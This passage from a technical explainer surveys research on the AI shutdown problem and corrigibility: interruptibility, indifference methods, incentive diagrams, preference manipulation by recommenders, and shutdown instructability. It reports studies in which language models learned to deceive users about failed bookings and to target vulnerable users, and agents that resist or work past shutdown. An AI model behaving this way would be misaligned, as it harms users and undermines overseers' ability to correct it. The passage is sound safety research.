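where the maximum runs over the actions a available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Sarsa, a closely related method, moves its estimate towards

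r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

If γ is close to 1 and we count only the next reward, then once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value even when the operator forces a shutdown, so its value for going outside is about 1 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which is a forced shutdown half the time, so its value for going outside is about 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting boxes.

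Armstrong treats this as a case of corrective rewards in which the reward function stays the same and only the policy changes. For Q-learning, the correction is zero, because the maximum doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. For Sarsa, it is

α · γ · [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

where a is the action that the agent would have chosen, a′ is the one that the operator imposed, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With this correction, Sarsa learns as if nobody had interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong get the same effect by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from its own policy in place of the forced one.

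They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa have this property in a finite environment where the agent can reach any situation from any other, and that ordinary Sarsa does not. They also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could run such an agent, but it is a counterexample to the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruption.

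The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it cannot do if an interruption always stops it. The agent must therefore ignore some presses of the button, but a shrinking share of them over time. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance of obeying at step t is 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent still ignores about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration.

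The result applies to a narrower problem than the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, so an interruption tells the agent nothing about its goal. According to Arbital, their agents also cannot modify themselves, so the result doesn't address whether an agent would keep its switch. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every learning method is as easy to repair, and they expect that planned interruptions, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night, may need a different solution, because the agent should finish or secure its work beforehand. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn side by side, where interrupting one can also change what the others experience.

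### Compensation and the counterfactual methods

The three approaches ask for different things from the designer.

| | Compensation | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Accurate estimates of what both goals are worth at the moment of the change | A default policy, and a model of what people would have done under it | Rare events that the agent cannot affect, each possible only with its own outcome of X |
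| What it guarantees | The agent does what is best under R_0 before the change and under R_1 after it | No policy changes the expected weight on either goal | Once X is settled, the agent maximises the matching reward function |
| Whether the real event steers | Yes, if the switch is still intact | Only as evidence of what would have happened | Yes |
| How the agent prepares for R_1 | Not at all | According to the counterfactual's probability | According to the odds of the rare events |

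*Compensation here means Armstrong's corrective reward with ε at zero.*

A penalty of 0.01 for pouring stopped the concert robot with the causal counterfactual from serving most customers. The same penalty would not change whom a compensated robot served, because with compensation the agent's reward counts in full in every branch.

A compensated agent's indifference to the new goal is more dangerous. With the causal counterfactual, the designer could adjust the device's odds so that the robot at the pottery kiln waited while the operator ran to the stop button. A compensated robot values the firing at 4, its full value under R_0, even if it is certain the operator will reach the button in time, because the compensatory reward will offset any harm the firing does under R_1. To prevent this, the designer has to make R_0 penalise anything that would be hard to undo after the button is pressed.

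## Does cutting the causal path to the reward stop the manipulation?

Compensation offsets what an agent would gain by influencing an event. A designer can instead define the reward so that it doesn't depend on that influence. The policy counterfactual does this for a stop button. The agent can still lock the door, but doing so no longer changes the weight on either goal. Causal influence diagrams let a designer check a whole system for ways the agent could influence its reward, including by changing people's opinions.

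### Drawing the routes to a reward

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. A square is a decision the agent makes, a diamond (utility node) is a quantity it maximises, and a circle (chance node) is anything else that matters. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. The arrows never form a loop.

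In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) draw such a diagram for a system that recommends social media posts. The square is the choice of posts and the diamond is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from the square to the diamond. Another runs from the square to a circle for the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and a third runs from that circle to the diamond, because people's opinions affect what they click on. A circle for the user's original opinions has arrows to the later opinions and to a model of the user, which the system consults when it chooses posts.

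An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of raising its reward. Carey and colleagues prove that, in a problem with a single decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. The user's later opinions meet this test. The system would also get more clicks if it could choose the user's original opinions, but it has no instrumental control incentive on them because the posts cannot change them. Under an older definition, which ignored what the agent can do, a chess program has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it cannot make that happen.

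The formal definition, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give it, compares two expected utilities. Let M be the variable, U the utility and c what the agent observes. Suppose that the agent makes its best decision, but M alone takes the value it would have had after some other decision d. Write U_{M_d} for the resulting utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on M if, under every optimal policy, some d gives

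E(U_{M_d} | c) ≠ E(U | c)

In an example from Koen Holtman, a system picks five posts, and a user sees them one after another until they fail to click. A post about cats gets a click with probability 0.5. The first post about pandas gets one with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks on it becomes fond enough of pandas to click on every later panda post. Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the system shows pandas. If it showed pandas while the user's opinions stayed as they would have been after cat posts, every panda post would get a click with probability 0.4, and the average would fall to 0.66. Since 0.66 differs from 2, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

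The graphical test follows from the definition. If no path leads from the decision through M to the utility, then either the decision cannot change M or M cannot change the utility, so the two expected values are equal. If there is a path, the proof constructs a case in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent then earns 1 by choosing 1, and would earn 0 if M behaved as though the agent had chosen 0.

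A causal path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know which arrows to draw.

### Clicks from a user who never changed

The designers of a recommender cannot stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can choose what to reward. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. There is then no causal path from the user's later opinions to the reward. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that suit the user.

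In Holtman's example, five panda posts now score 0.66 and five cat posts score 0.97, so the system shows cats. Holtman describes this as a kind of myopia, because the system does less to change the user's opinions than it would need to do to get the most clicks.

The fix depends on a model that predicts what the user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced them. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data from users who each saw a single post. Holtman replies that posts are not independent in practice, and that one post per user leaves very little data. It is also hard to infer one person's original opinions from their clicks. Real systems would have to pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate opinions before the posts from opinions after them.

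Carey and colleagues also caution that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

### A longsword and a flaming mace

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed this caveat into a criticism of the whole approach. In their example, a mobile game uses a scheme from a real patent to choose a new player's first opponent. It picks a stronger player who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item was the reason, and buys it.

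In the diagram, the choice of opponent is the decision and the newcomer's spending is the utility. The newcomer's ranking of the items, R (not a reward function here), lies between them. The counterfactual fix rewards the game for what the newcomer would have spent with their original ranking, everything else being equal. But everything else includes the newcomer's knowledge of how to play, K, which also depends on the match.

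Suppose the game sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom. The two swords are equally good and the newcomer knows this, but the flashy one costs more. The game can follow a policy of choosing an opponent with a longsword, or one of choosing an equally skilled opponent with the flashy sword. Both matches teach the newcomer that swords are useful, so K is the same under either policy. R doesn't change after a match against the longsword, but a match against the flashy sword moves that sword up the ranking.

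If the reward is real spending, the game chooses the opponent with the flashy sword. With the fix, it predicts that a newcomer with the original ranking would buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by showing the flashy one, but it also has no reason to avoid showing it. Armstrong and Gorman point out that such a fix often removes only part of the incentive for the bad policy and still allows it.

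In a variant of the example, the Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace Of Doom replaces the flashy sword. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but players handle it differently, and a newcomer who watches an expert use it learns something about maces. The choice of opponent now changes both K and R.

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge, K | Ranking, R | Predicted spending if it depends on R | Predicted spending if it depends on K |
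|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | How to use swords | Both weapons equal | 2 | 2 |
| Mace | How to use maces | Mace is better | 10 | 10 |
| Mace, but with the original ranking | How to use maces | Both weapons equal | 2 | 10 |

*Armstrong and Gorman's example, with invented prices of 2 for the longsword and 10 for the mace.*

Many newcomers play the game, but they all belong to the first two rows, and both explanations of spending fit those rows perfectly. The fix requires a prediction for the last row, which never occurs. If the game has learned that spending depends on the ranking, it predicts 2 and the fix works. If it has learned that spending depends on knowledge, it predicts 10 and keeps promoting the mace, just as it would without the fix.

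Mixing the two explanations barely helps. If the game attributes half of the difference in spending to knowledge and half to the ranking, it predicts 6 for the last row. The incentive is weaker, but 6 is more than 2, so the game still chooses the mace. With these prices, it loses its preference for the mace only if it attributes none of the difference to knowledge.

Armstrong and Gorman accept that an AI with enough data might learn what happens in the last row. But newcomers who learn about maces and keep their original ranking would be unusual. One might be an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The game would then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists do.

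As an alternative, they suggest Armstrong's designs based on a random future event, which is independent of everything the agent does now, so no present variable can serve as a proxy for it. They are less sure about a counterfactual over the agent's own policy, because it may not be independent of the other variables the agent considers. The weight of this counterfactual is unriggable in the agent's model, but that model may be inaccurate if the agent has rarely followed the default policy and so has little data to learn from.

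### Motive and side effect

In a reply to the criticism, the researchers behind the graphical test agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even if it has no control incentive on it. They thought this especially likely when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to separate the motive from the side effect. *Agent Incentives* also states this limit. Its definition finds no incentive on a variable that has no path to the utility, even if all optimal policies affect that variable in a particular way.

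Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects. If two variables carry information about each other, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the one the designer meant to protect. A side effect could shift newcomers' rankings in any direction, but the game with the mace keeps pushing them towards the expensive item.

The graphical test gives a warning in this case if the diagram includes K, because arrows lead from the choice of opponent to knowledge and on to predicted spending. A designer who draws only the ranking will get no warning. The theorem is correct about the variables in the diagram, but it doesn't specify which variables to include, and Armstrong and Gorman's objection is strongest on this point.

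Holtman drew the example with two additional arrows. One runs from knowledge to the ranking and makes the correlation explicit. The other runs straight from the choice of opponent to spending, to cover cases such as an opponent who takes everything the newcomer owns, so that the newcomer has to buy replacements. In his version, the agent plans in a counterfactual model and then carries out the plan in the real world. The designer can cut both the path through the ranking and the path through knowledge in the planning model.

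Every further cut makes the game worse at increasing real spending. Holtman observes that a designer who wants to cut every path could more easily let a random number generator choose the opponents. He prefers to say that these designs "suppress" an incentive, and he uses the same word for designs that rely on compensation. The game still maximises purchases by any route left in its planning model, and the opponents it chooses still affect what newcomers think.

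### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the method to agents that act over many steps. They separate off a "delicate" part of the world that is hard to write a good reward for and easy for an agent to abuse. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent scores each action by the reward that action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have after a default action.

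The designer can estimate this development in three ways: by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how the delicate part changes, or by holding that part in its present state. Farquhar and colleagues treat the counterfactual constructions of Armstrong's and Everitt's groups as examples of the first method, with the reward function, or the process that determines it, as the delicate part.

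In the smallest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

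This agent has no motive to push, but also none to be careful. In an invented variant, a third route is worth 1.1 because the agent can run along it without slowing down, knocking the person into the river as it goes. The agent takes this route because its objective is calculated as if the person were standing on the path, whatever happens to them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions without a motive to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet. A single bad example can show that the delicate part is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that it is stable. They relate this problem to Armstrong and Gorman's criticism. If the posts that most interest a user also happen to radicalise that user, a system can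 radicalise the user without any incentive to do so.

Path-specific objectives are also difficult to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot measure the necessary effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe a world in which the agent acts one way while people's opinions develop as if it had acted another way. The designer needs a simulation or extra assumptions, just as the game needed a prediction for newcomers who never existed.

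They tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences, with similar accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system chose articles at random. A recommender that predicts well keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics whatever the system's incentives.

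### Measuring the change in preferences

A designer can measure how much a system shifts users' preferences and penalize it for doing so, even if the system has no incentive to shift them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a system goes into use. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

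The method scores the items users choose against three sets of preferences: the ones they hold at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which stand for natural change. The new reward is the sum of the three scores. Changing users' preferences can still raise the first score, but it tends to lower the other two, because users then choose items they would have valued less under their initial or natural preferences. The method therefore penalises preference changes even when they are only side effects.

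In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared systems that maximised immediate engagement with systems that planned over a longer period.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
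| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

*Average total score of each recommender, as judged by each set of preferences.*

Without the penalty, the long-term system moved users towards preferences that made their choices easier to predict. The penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

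These figures come from training and testing with the simulated users' true dynamics, which no real company would know. When the researchers instead learned the dynamics from past data, the penalised system still did much better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. Under the learned dynamics, the unpenalised system's estimated total was 7.17, more than twice the true value, but the estimates still ranked the two systems correctly. The researchers had designed the simulation so that a system would gain by manipulating its users, and real preferences are likely to change in more complicated ways.

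In their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues define influence more broadly than an instrumental control incentive. A policy influences a person if it makes their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, whether or not the system gains by it. By this definition, a reward based on someone's original preferences can still favour influence. If Bob, the man in their earlier example, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest in conspiracies, the same content turns him back into a believer. The reward does not depend on Bob's new preferences, but it still favours showing him content that keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

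A short planning horizon also cuts off rewards that would come through later changes in a person, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A system that plans only one step ahead does not convert an ordinary Bob, because the reward for doing so would come only later. It does show clickbait, which increases engagement immediately but later makes users lose trust in the system. A system with a longer horizon avoids clickbait because of that loss of trust.

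Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding all influence by allowing only policies that leave the natural development of preferences unchanged. In most of their examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing. A milder rule allows influence if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could develop. In Bob's case, this rule also leaves only inaction, because his two possible selves disagree about conspiracy content. Neither rule would be much use for a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

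### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what language models learn when their reward is user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings and trained the model to produce more replies like those in the best and fewer like those in the worst.

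Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to do things such as take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users, who could not check, that the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. It also learned to agree strongly with extreme political opinions.

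The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it did no worse than before training.

A reward based on unchanged opinions would help with some of these behaviours but not others. When a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, the model's advice can affect their decision, which in turn affects their later rating. If the reward were based on the decision the user would have made without the advice, the model would gain nothing by pushing them. But each therapy conversation had only one reply, and the vulnerable users wanted encouragement from the start. A model of their original opinions would predict the same approval for a harmful reply, because that approval does not depend on any change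 in the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, although the model then did better on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to win approval in a way the filter was less able to recognise, by talking users out of their trips. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

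Real users may be harder to exploit than the simulated ones, and the researchers call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. But they also found the effect in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns, so the models learned these behaviours without long-term planning. In trial runs with up to ten turns, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

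## When is an agent without a motive to interfere also obedient?

An agent with no motive to interfere with its stop button can still keep going after someone presses it. With the policy counterfactual, the garden robot kept cutting down the pear tree after its owner pressed the button. A different agent might obey every press but leave its operator so badly informed that she never sees a reason to press. People don't control either agent, even though neither gains by changing the probability of a press.

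Soares and colleagues asked for more than indifference when they defined corrigibility. They listed four requirements:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least tells the programmers that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too.

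An indifferent agent may fail the third requirement by leaving a broken button unrepaired. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) replaces the informal list with properties that a designer can test for by observing an agent's behavior.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the model, the agent first makes a decision that may affect what the person knows or wants. The person then either requests a shutdown or stays silent, and the agent decides whether to comply. A separate variable records whether the agent and any agents it has built really shut down, because an agent that is willing to stop may already have launched copies that are not. The person's utility measures how good the outcome is for them, with zero as the acceptable level.

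Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Only some users benefit from the conversation. The chatbot can steer the conversation to keep a user from leaving, and it can open a new window when the user tells it to close.

They define three properties:

- **Obedience:** the agent is certain to shut down if the person requests it, or P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that the condition also covers requests imposed from outside, in situations where this person would normally have stayed silent.
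- **Vigilance:** the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. They may also request one when it isn't needed. The agent has to ensure that the person is vigilant.
- **Caution:** if the agent shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least zero.

An agent with all three properties is shutdown instructable. Caution rules out a case that obedience and vigilance allow. Suppose an agent has taken over a hospital's power supply. Even if it would obey any request and its operator is perfectly vigilant, she will not ask it to stop if patients would die as a result.

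Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever the person's information favours a shutdown, vigilance means that the person requests one, and obedience means that the agent then shuts down. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected utility is therefore no lower than if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would give at least zero.

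The request can be riggable under this definition. For example, the definition allows the chatbot to tell a user truthfully that they have been online for six hours, even though this makes a request to stop more likely. Vigilance restricts the kind of influence an agent may have, while an unriggable event excludes all influence on its probability. Vigilance is closer to what an operator wants from a stop button, but it is much harder to check because the designer has to know when a request would be warranted.

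A shutdown instructable agent can still manipulate people. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the person is better off overall, they need not request a shutdown, even if they are vigilant. Shutdown instructability also depends on the person as well as the agent, so a chatbot that is shutdown instructable with an attentive user may not be with one who is half asleep.

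### Stopping at the right time without being told

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define a kind of agent that does not need it. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the person's information favours a shutdown, whether or not the person asks.

Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its users into requesting the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they request. It stops exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but it is not shutdown instructable because it manipulates its users and disobeys their instructions.

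The harm appears if the user's values change. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot gives them a utility of −1, while shutting it down would give 0. Carey and Everitt describe this failure using non-obstruction, a property first proposed by the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner. An agent is non-obstructive over a range of possible changes in a person's values and behaviour if, after each change, the person does at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down.

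There is a proof that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the person vigilant. If the agent would disobey one possible request, someone could have values for which that request matters enormously. The same argument applies to a single lapse in vigilance.

| Property | What it guarantees | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
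| Shutdown instructability | Expected utility of at least zero, shutdown alignment, and non-obstruction as long as the person stays vigilant | Manipulation about other matters, if the agent does enough good |
| Obedience and vigilance without caution | Non-obstruction as long as the person stays vigilant | An agent that makes itself too costly to turn off |
| Shutdown alignment | Expected utility of at least zero, if the agent is also cautious | Manipulation and disobedience |

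A shutdown aligned agent ensures that the person is vigilant and obeys every shutdown request that actually occurs if it meets four conditions. It must be cautious, be able to bring about its own shutdown, not shut down every time, and be unsure enough about the person's values that a shutdown might be right whenever the person has requested one or failed to be vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this weak shutdown instructability, because it doesn't cover requests that would come only through some outside intervention.

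### An obedient agent with a silent operator

Compensation removes the motive to influence a request, and so does causal indifference, Taylor's design in which an outside intervention sets the button. Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of agent obey but still harm the person.

For example, suppose an operator is equally likely to need the agent running or shut down. If the agent leaves her alone, she requests a shutdown exactly when she needs one. If it flatters her, she fails to request a shutdown half the times she needs one. Flattery also raises the agent's ordinary reward from 10 to 11 if it keeps running, but doesn't change that reward if it shuts down.

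The compensated agent considers only cases without a request, where flattery earns it 11 instead of 10. The causally indifferent agent considers its rewards both when the request is made to happen and when it is prevented. Flattery gains it 1 in one case and loses it nothing in the other. Both agents therefore flatter her, but they shut down whenever she asks.

Suppose the operator gets 1 if the agent runs when she needs it, −4 if it runs when it should have stopped, and 0 if it is shut down. She can expect 0.5 without flattery and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.5 with it, so a flattering agent is worse for her than no agent. In Carey and Everitt's own version, the person ends up with −1/4. The agents would flatter her even if it had no effect on her requests, so keeping her quiet is not their motive, and a design that only removes the motive to influence her cannot prevent the flattery.

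Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes the person's utility the agent's goal, which rules out this failure if the agent understands people correctly. Carey and Everitt show what can happen if it doesn't. In their example, a person has one of three equally likely wishes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and wish 0 is for the agent to shut down. Acting on the right wish is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent can first manipulate the person, which adds a small gain but distorts what the person says.

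Suppose the agent believes that a manipulated person reports the next number, with 0 after 2. It manipulates them and then subtracts one from whatever they say. If it is right, it fulfils every wish and earns slightly more than 2/3. But this person in fact reports the previous number:

| Real wish | What the person says | What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut down) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
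| 1 | 0 (shut down) | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (shuts down) | 0 |

*The small gain from manipulation is left out. The payoffs are a reconstruction that reproduces the averages in the paper, whose text describes this person as always truthful, although the best policy it gives fits the person shown here.*

The average is −2/3. An agent that left the person alone and did what they said would earn 2/3 however manipulation would have changed their answers, so it does not need a correct theory of how manipulated people talk.

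Carey and Everitt analyse four algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it can achieve | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Weak shutdown instructability | An indifferent agent happens to leave the person vigilant and itself able to obey, both answers remain possible, and shutting down is never harmful |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | An indifferent agent happens to leave the person vigilant and to be cautious, and an obedient policy exists |
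| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the person's values, knows what they have observed and controls its own shutdown, and the person never requests a needless one |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | The agent can calculate obedience, vigilance and caution, and some policy satisfies all three |

A causally indifferent agent, unlike a compensated one, avoids building assistants that ignore a shutdown, but it has no incentive to keep the operator properly informed. Armstrong's Theorem 11 has the same gap, since it does not guarantee that she will press the button when she should.

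Carey and Everitt's own proposal is constrained optimisation, in which the agent maximises any reward the designer chooses, but only among policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to keep the person vigilant. The guarantee follows from the definition. But vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the person's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have little need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse.

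### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, worked out which assumptions about an agent's preferences are enough to make it interfere with a shutdown button. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the six assumptions of his First Theorem:

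- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects that it finds equally good.
- It predicts what it will do next and takes this into account.
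- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

These imply that an agent that prefers what happens without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one. The agent with the plain compound reward was a special case, but Thornley's agent doesn't need a reward function.

This would be harmless if useful agents rarely had a preference about being shut down. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that they usually do have one if their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects they either prefer one or are indifferent. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts. For a given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it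 must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, it can be indifferent about at most six, so it must have a preference about at least 30.

The Third Theorem concerns agents that will give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. Suppose also that it considers a final day without discoveries no better or worse than being shut down that morning. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up even more. An agent that prefers shutdown will make similar sacrifices to bring it about.

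An agent can leave the button alone only if its design breaks at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so the theorems help explain the methods in the earlier sections. A compensated agent breaks the assumption that its preferences don't depend on which other options are available, because its compensation changes with the options it has. The causal counterfactual breaks the assumption about attempted manipulation. In the example of the operator and the door, shutting down after a press earned 0.002 × 10 if the door was open and 1 × 10 if the agent had locked it, although the two histories were otherwise the same.

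A simpler way to break that assumption is to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, and still use a decoy button or a misleading argument. Even if it learned a general aversion, it might manipulate the button when it saw an unusually large gain from doing so.

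*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than drop it may still drop it when its owner says so. If people suddenly want to shut an agent down, this is also evidence that continuing could end badly, so the agent may then prefer to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes will also distinguish between following an order and defying one, contrary to Thornley's last assumption.

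How reassuring this is depends on what the agent cares about. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might take the operator's alarm as evidence of danger to people, but not as evidence that it will make fewer paperclips. An agent that does care about people can still misread them, as the example of the three wishes shows. The objection does show that the theorem alone doesn't prove that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which is the claim the paper examines. The paper also summarizes tests in which some leading current language models kept working past an announced shutdown to finish a task, but clearer instructions removed most or all of this resistance.

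### Agents without a preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between two prospects and still have none after one of them improves slightly. People sometimes face career choices like this, where a small increase in one salary doesn't make them prefer that career.

He proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. The fact-finder would prefer a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but would have no preference between any long run and any short one. Suppose resisting a shutdown makes a long run more likely but means the agent finds one fewer fact, however long it runs. Resisting is then worse at every length, so the agent doesn't do it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also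 argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which the agent can block or cause its own shutdown.

<br>

Under the obedience condition in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, blocking a shutdown is always the worse option once a person has asked for it.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained small agents towards this pattern in 2026, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes. The agents collected coins in a grid, where they could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The researchers scored them on two measures. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about every available length l:

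Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects at each length with the most it could have collected in that time:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (coins expected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both. But an agent can have a high usefulness score and still collect far less than it could have. Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run at most 100. An ordinary agent delays its shutdown and collects 100, while a neutral agent delays it only half the time and collects 50.5 on average. Both have a usefulness of 1. The loss grows with the value of the longer run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* considers this a large sacrifice for safety, since people often want an agent to take the time a task needs.

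A neutral agent can still disobey. The one in the grid delays its shutdown half the time, because delaying doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the further objection that an agent that compares only histories of the same length plans for a long run as if that run were certain, even if its chance of surviving a shutdown command is tiny. It might therefore hide supplies for use after a failed shutdown, provided that hiding them left it no worse off if the shutdown worked.

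### Scoring actions as if the agent refused updates

The construction in *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, starts by letting the agent refuse a change of goal without losing reward. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects any change of goal, including a shutdown, that arrives through an approved channel and one that accepts it. Since the agent can refuse this way, it has no reason to give up reward to prevent a request by other means.

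The designer then replaces the agent's goal. For each action a, the new reward is

R_C = Q(a, refuse) + δ · [accept]

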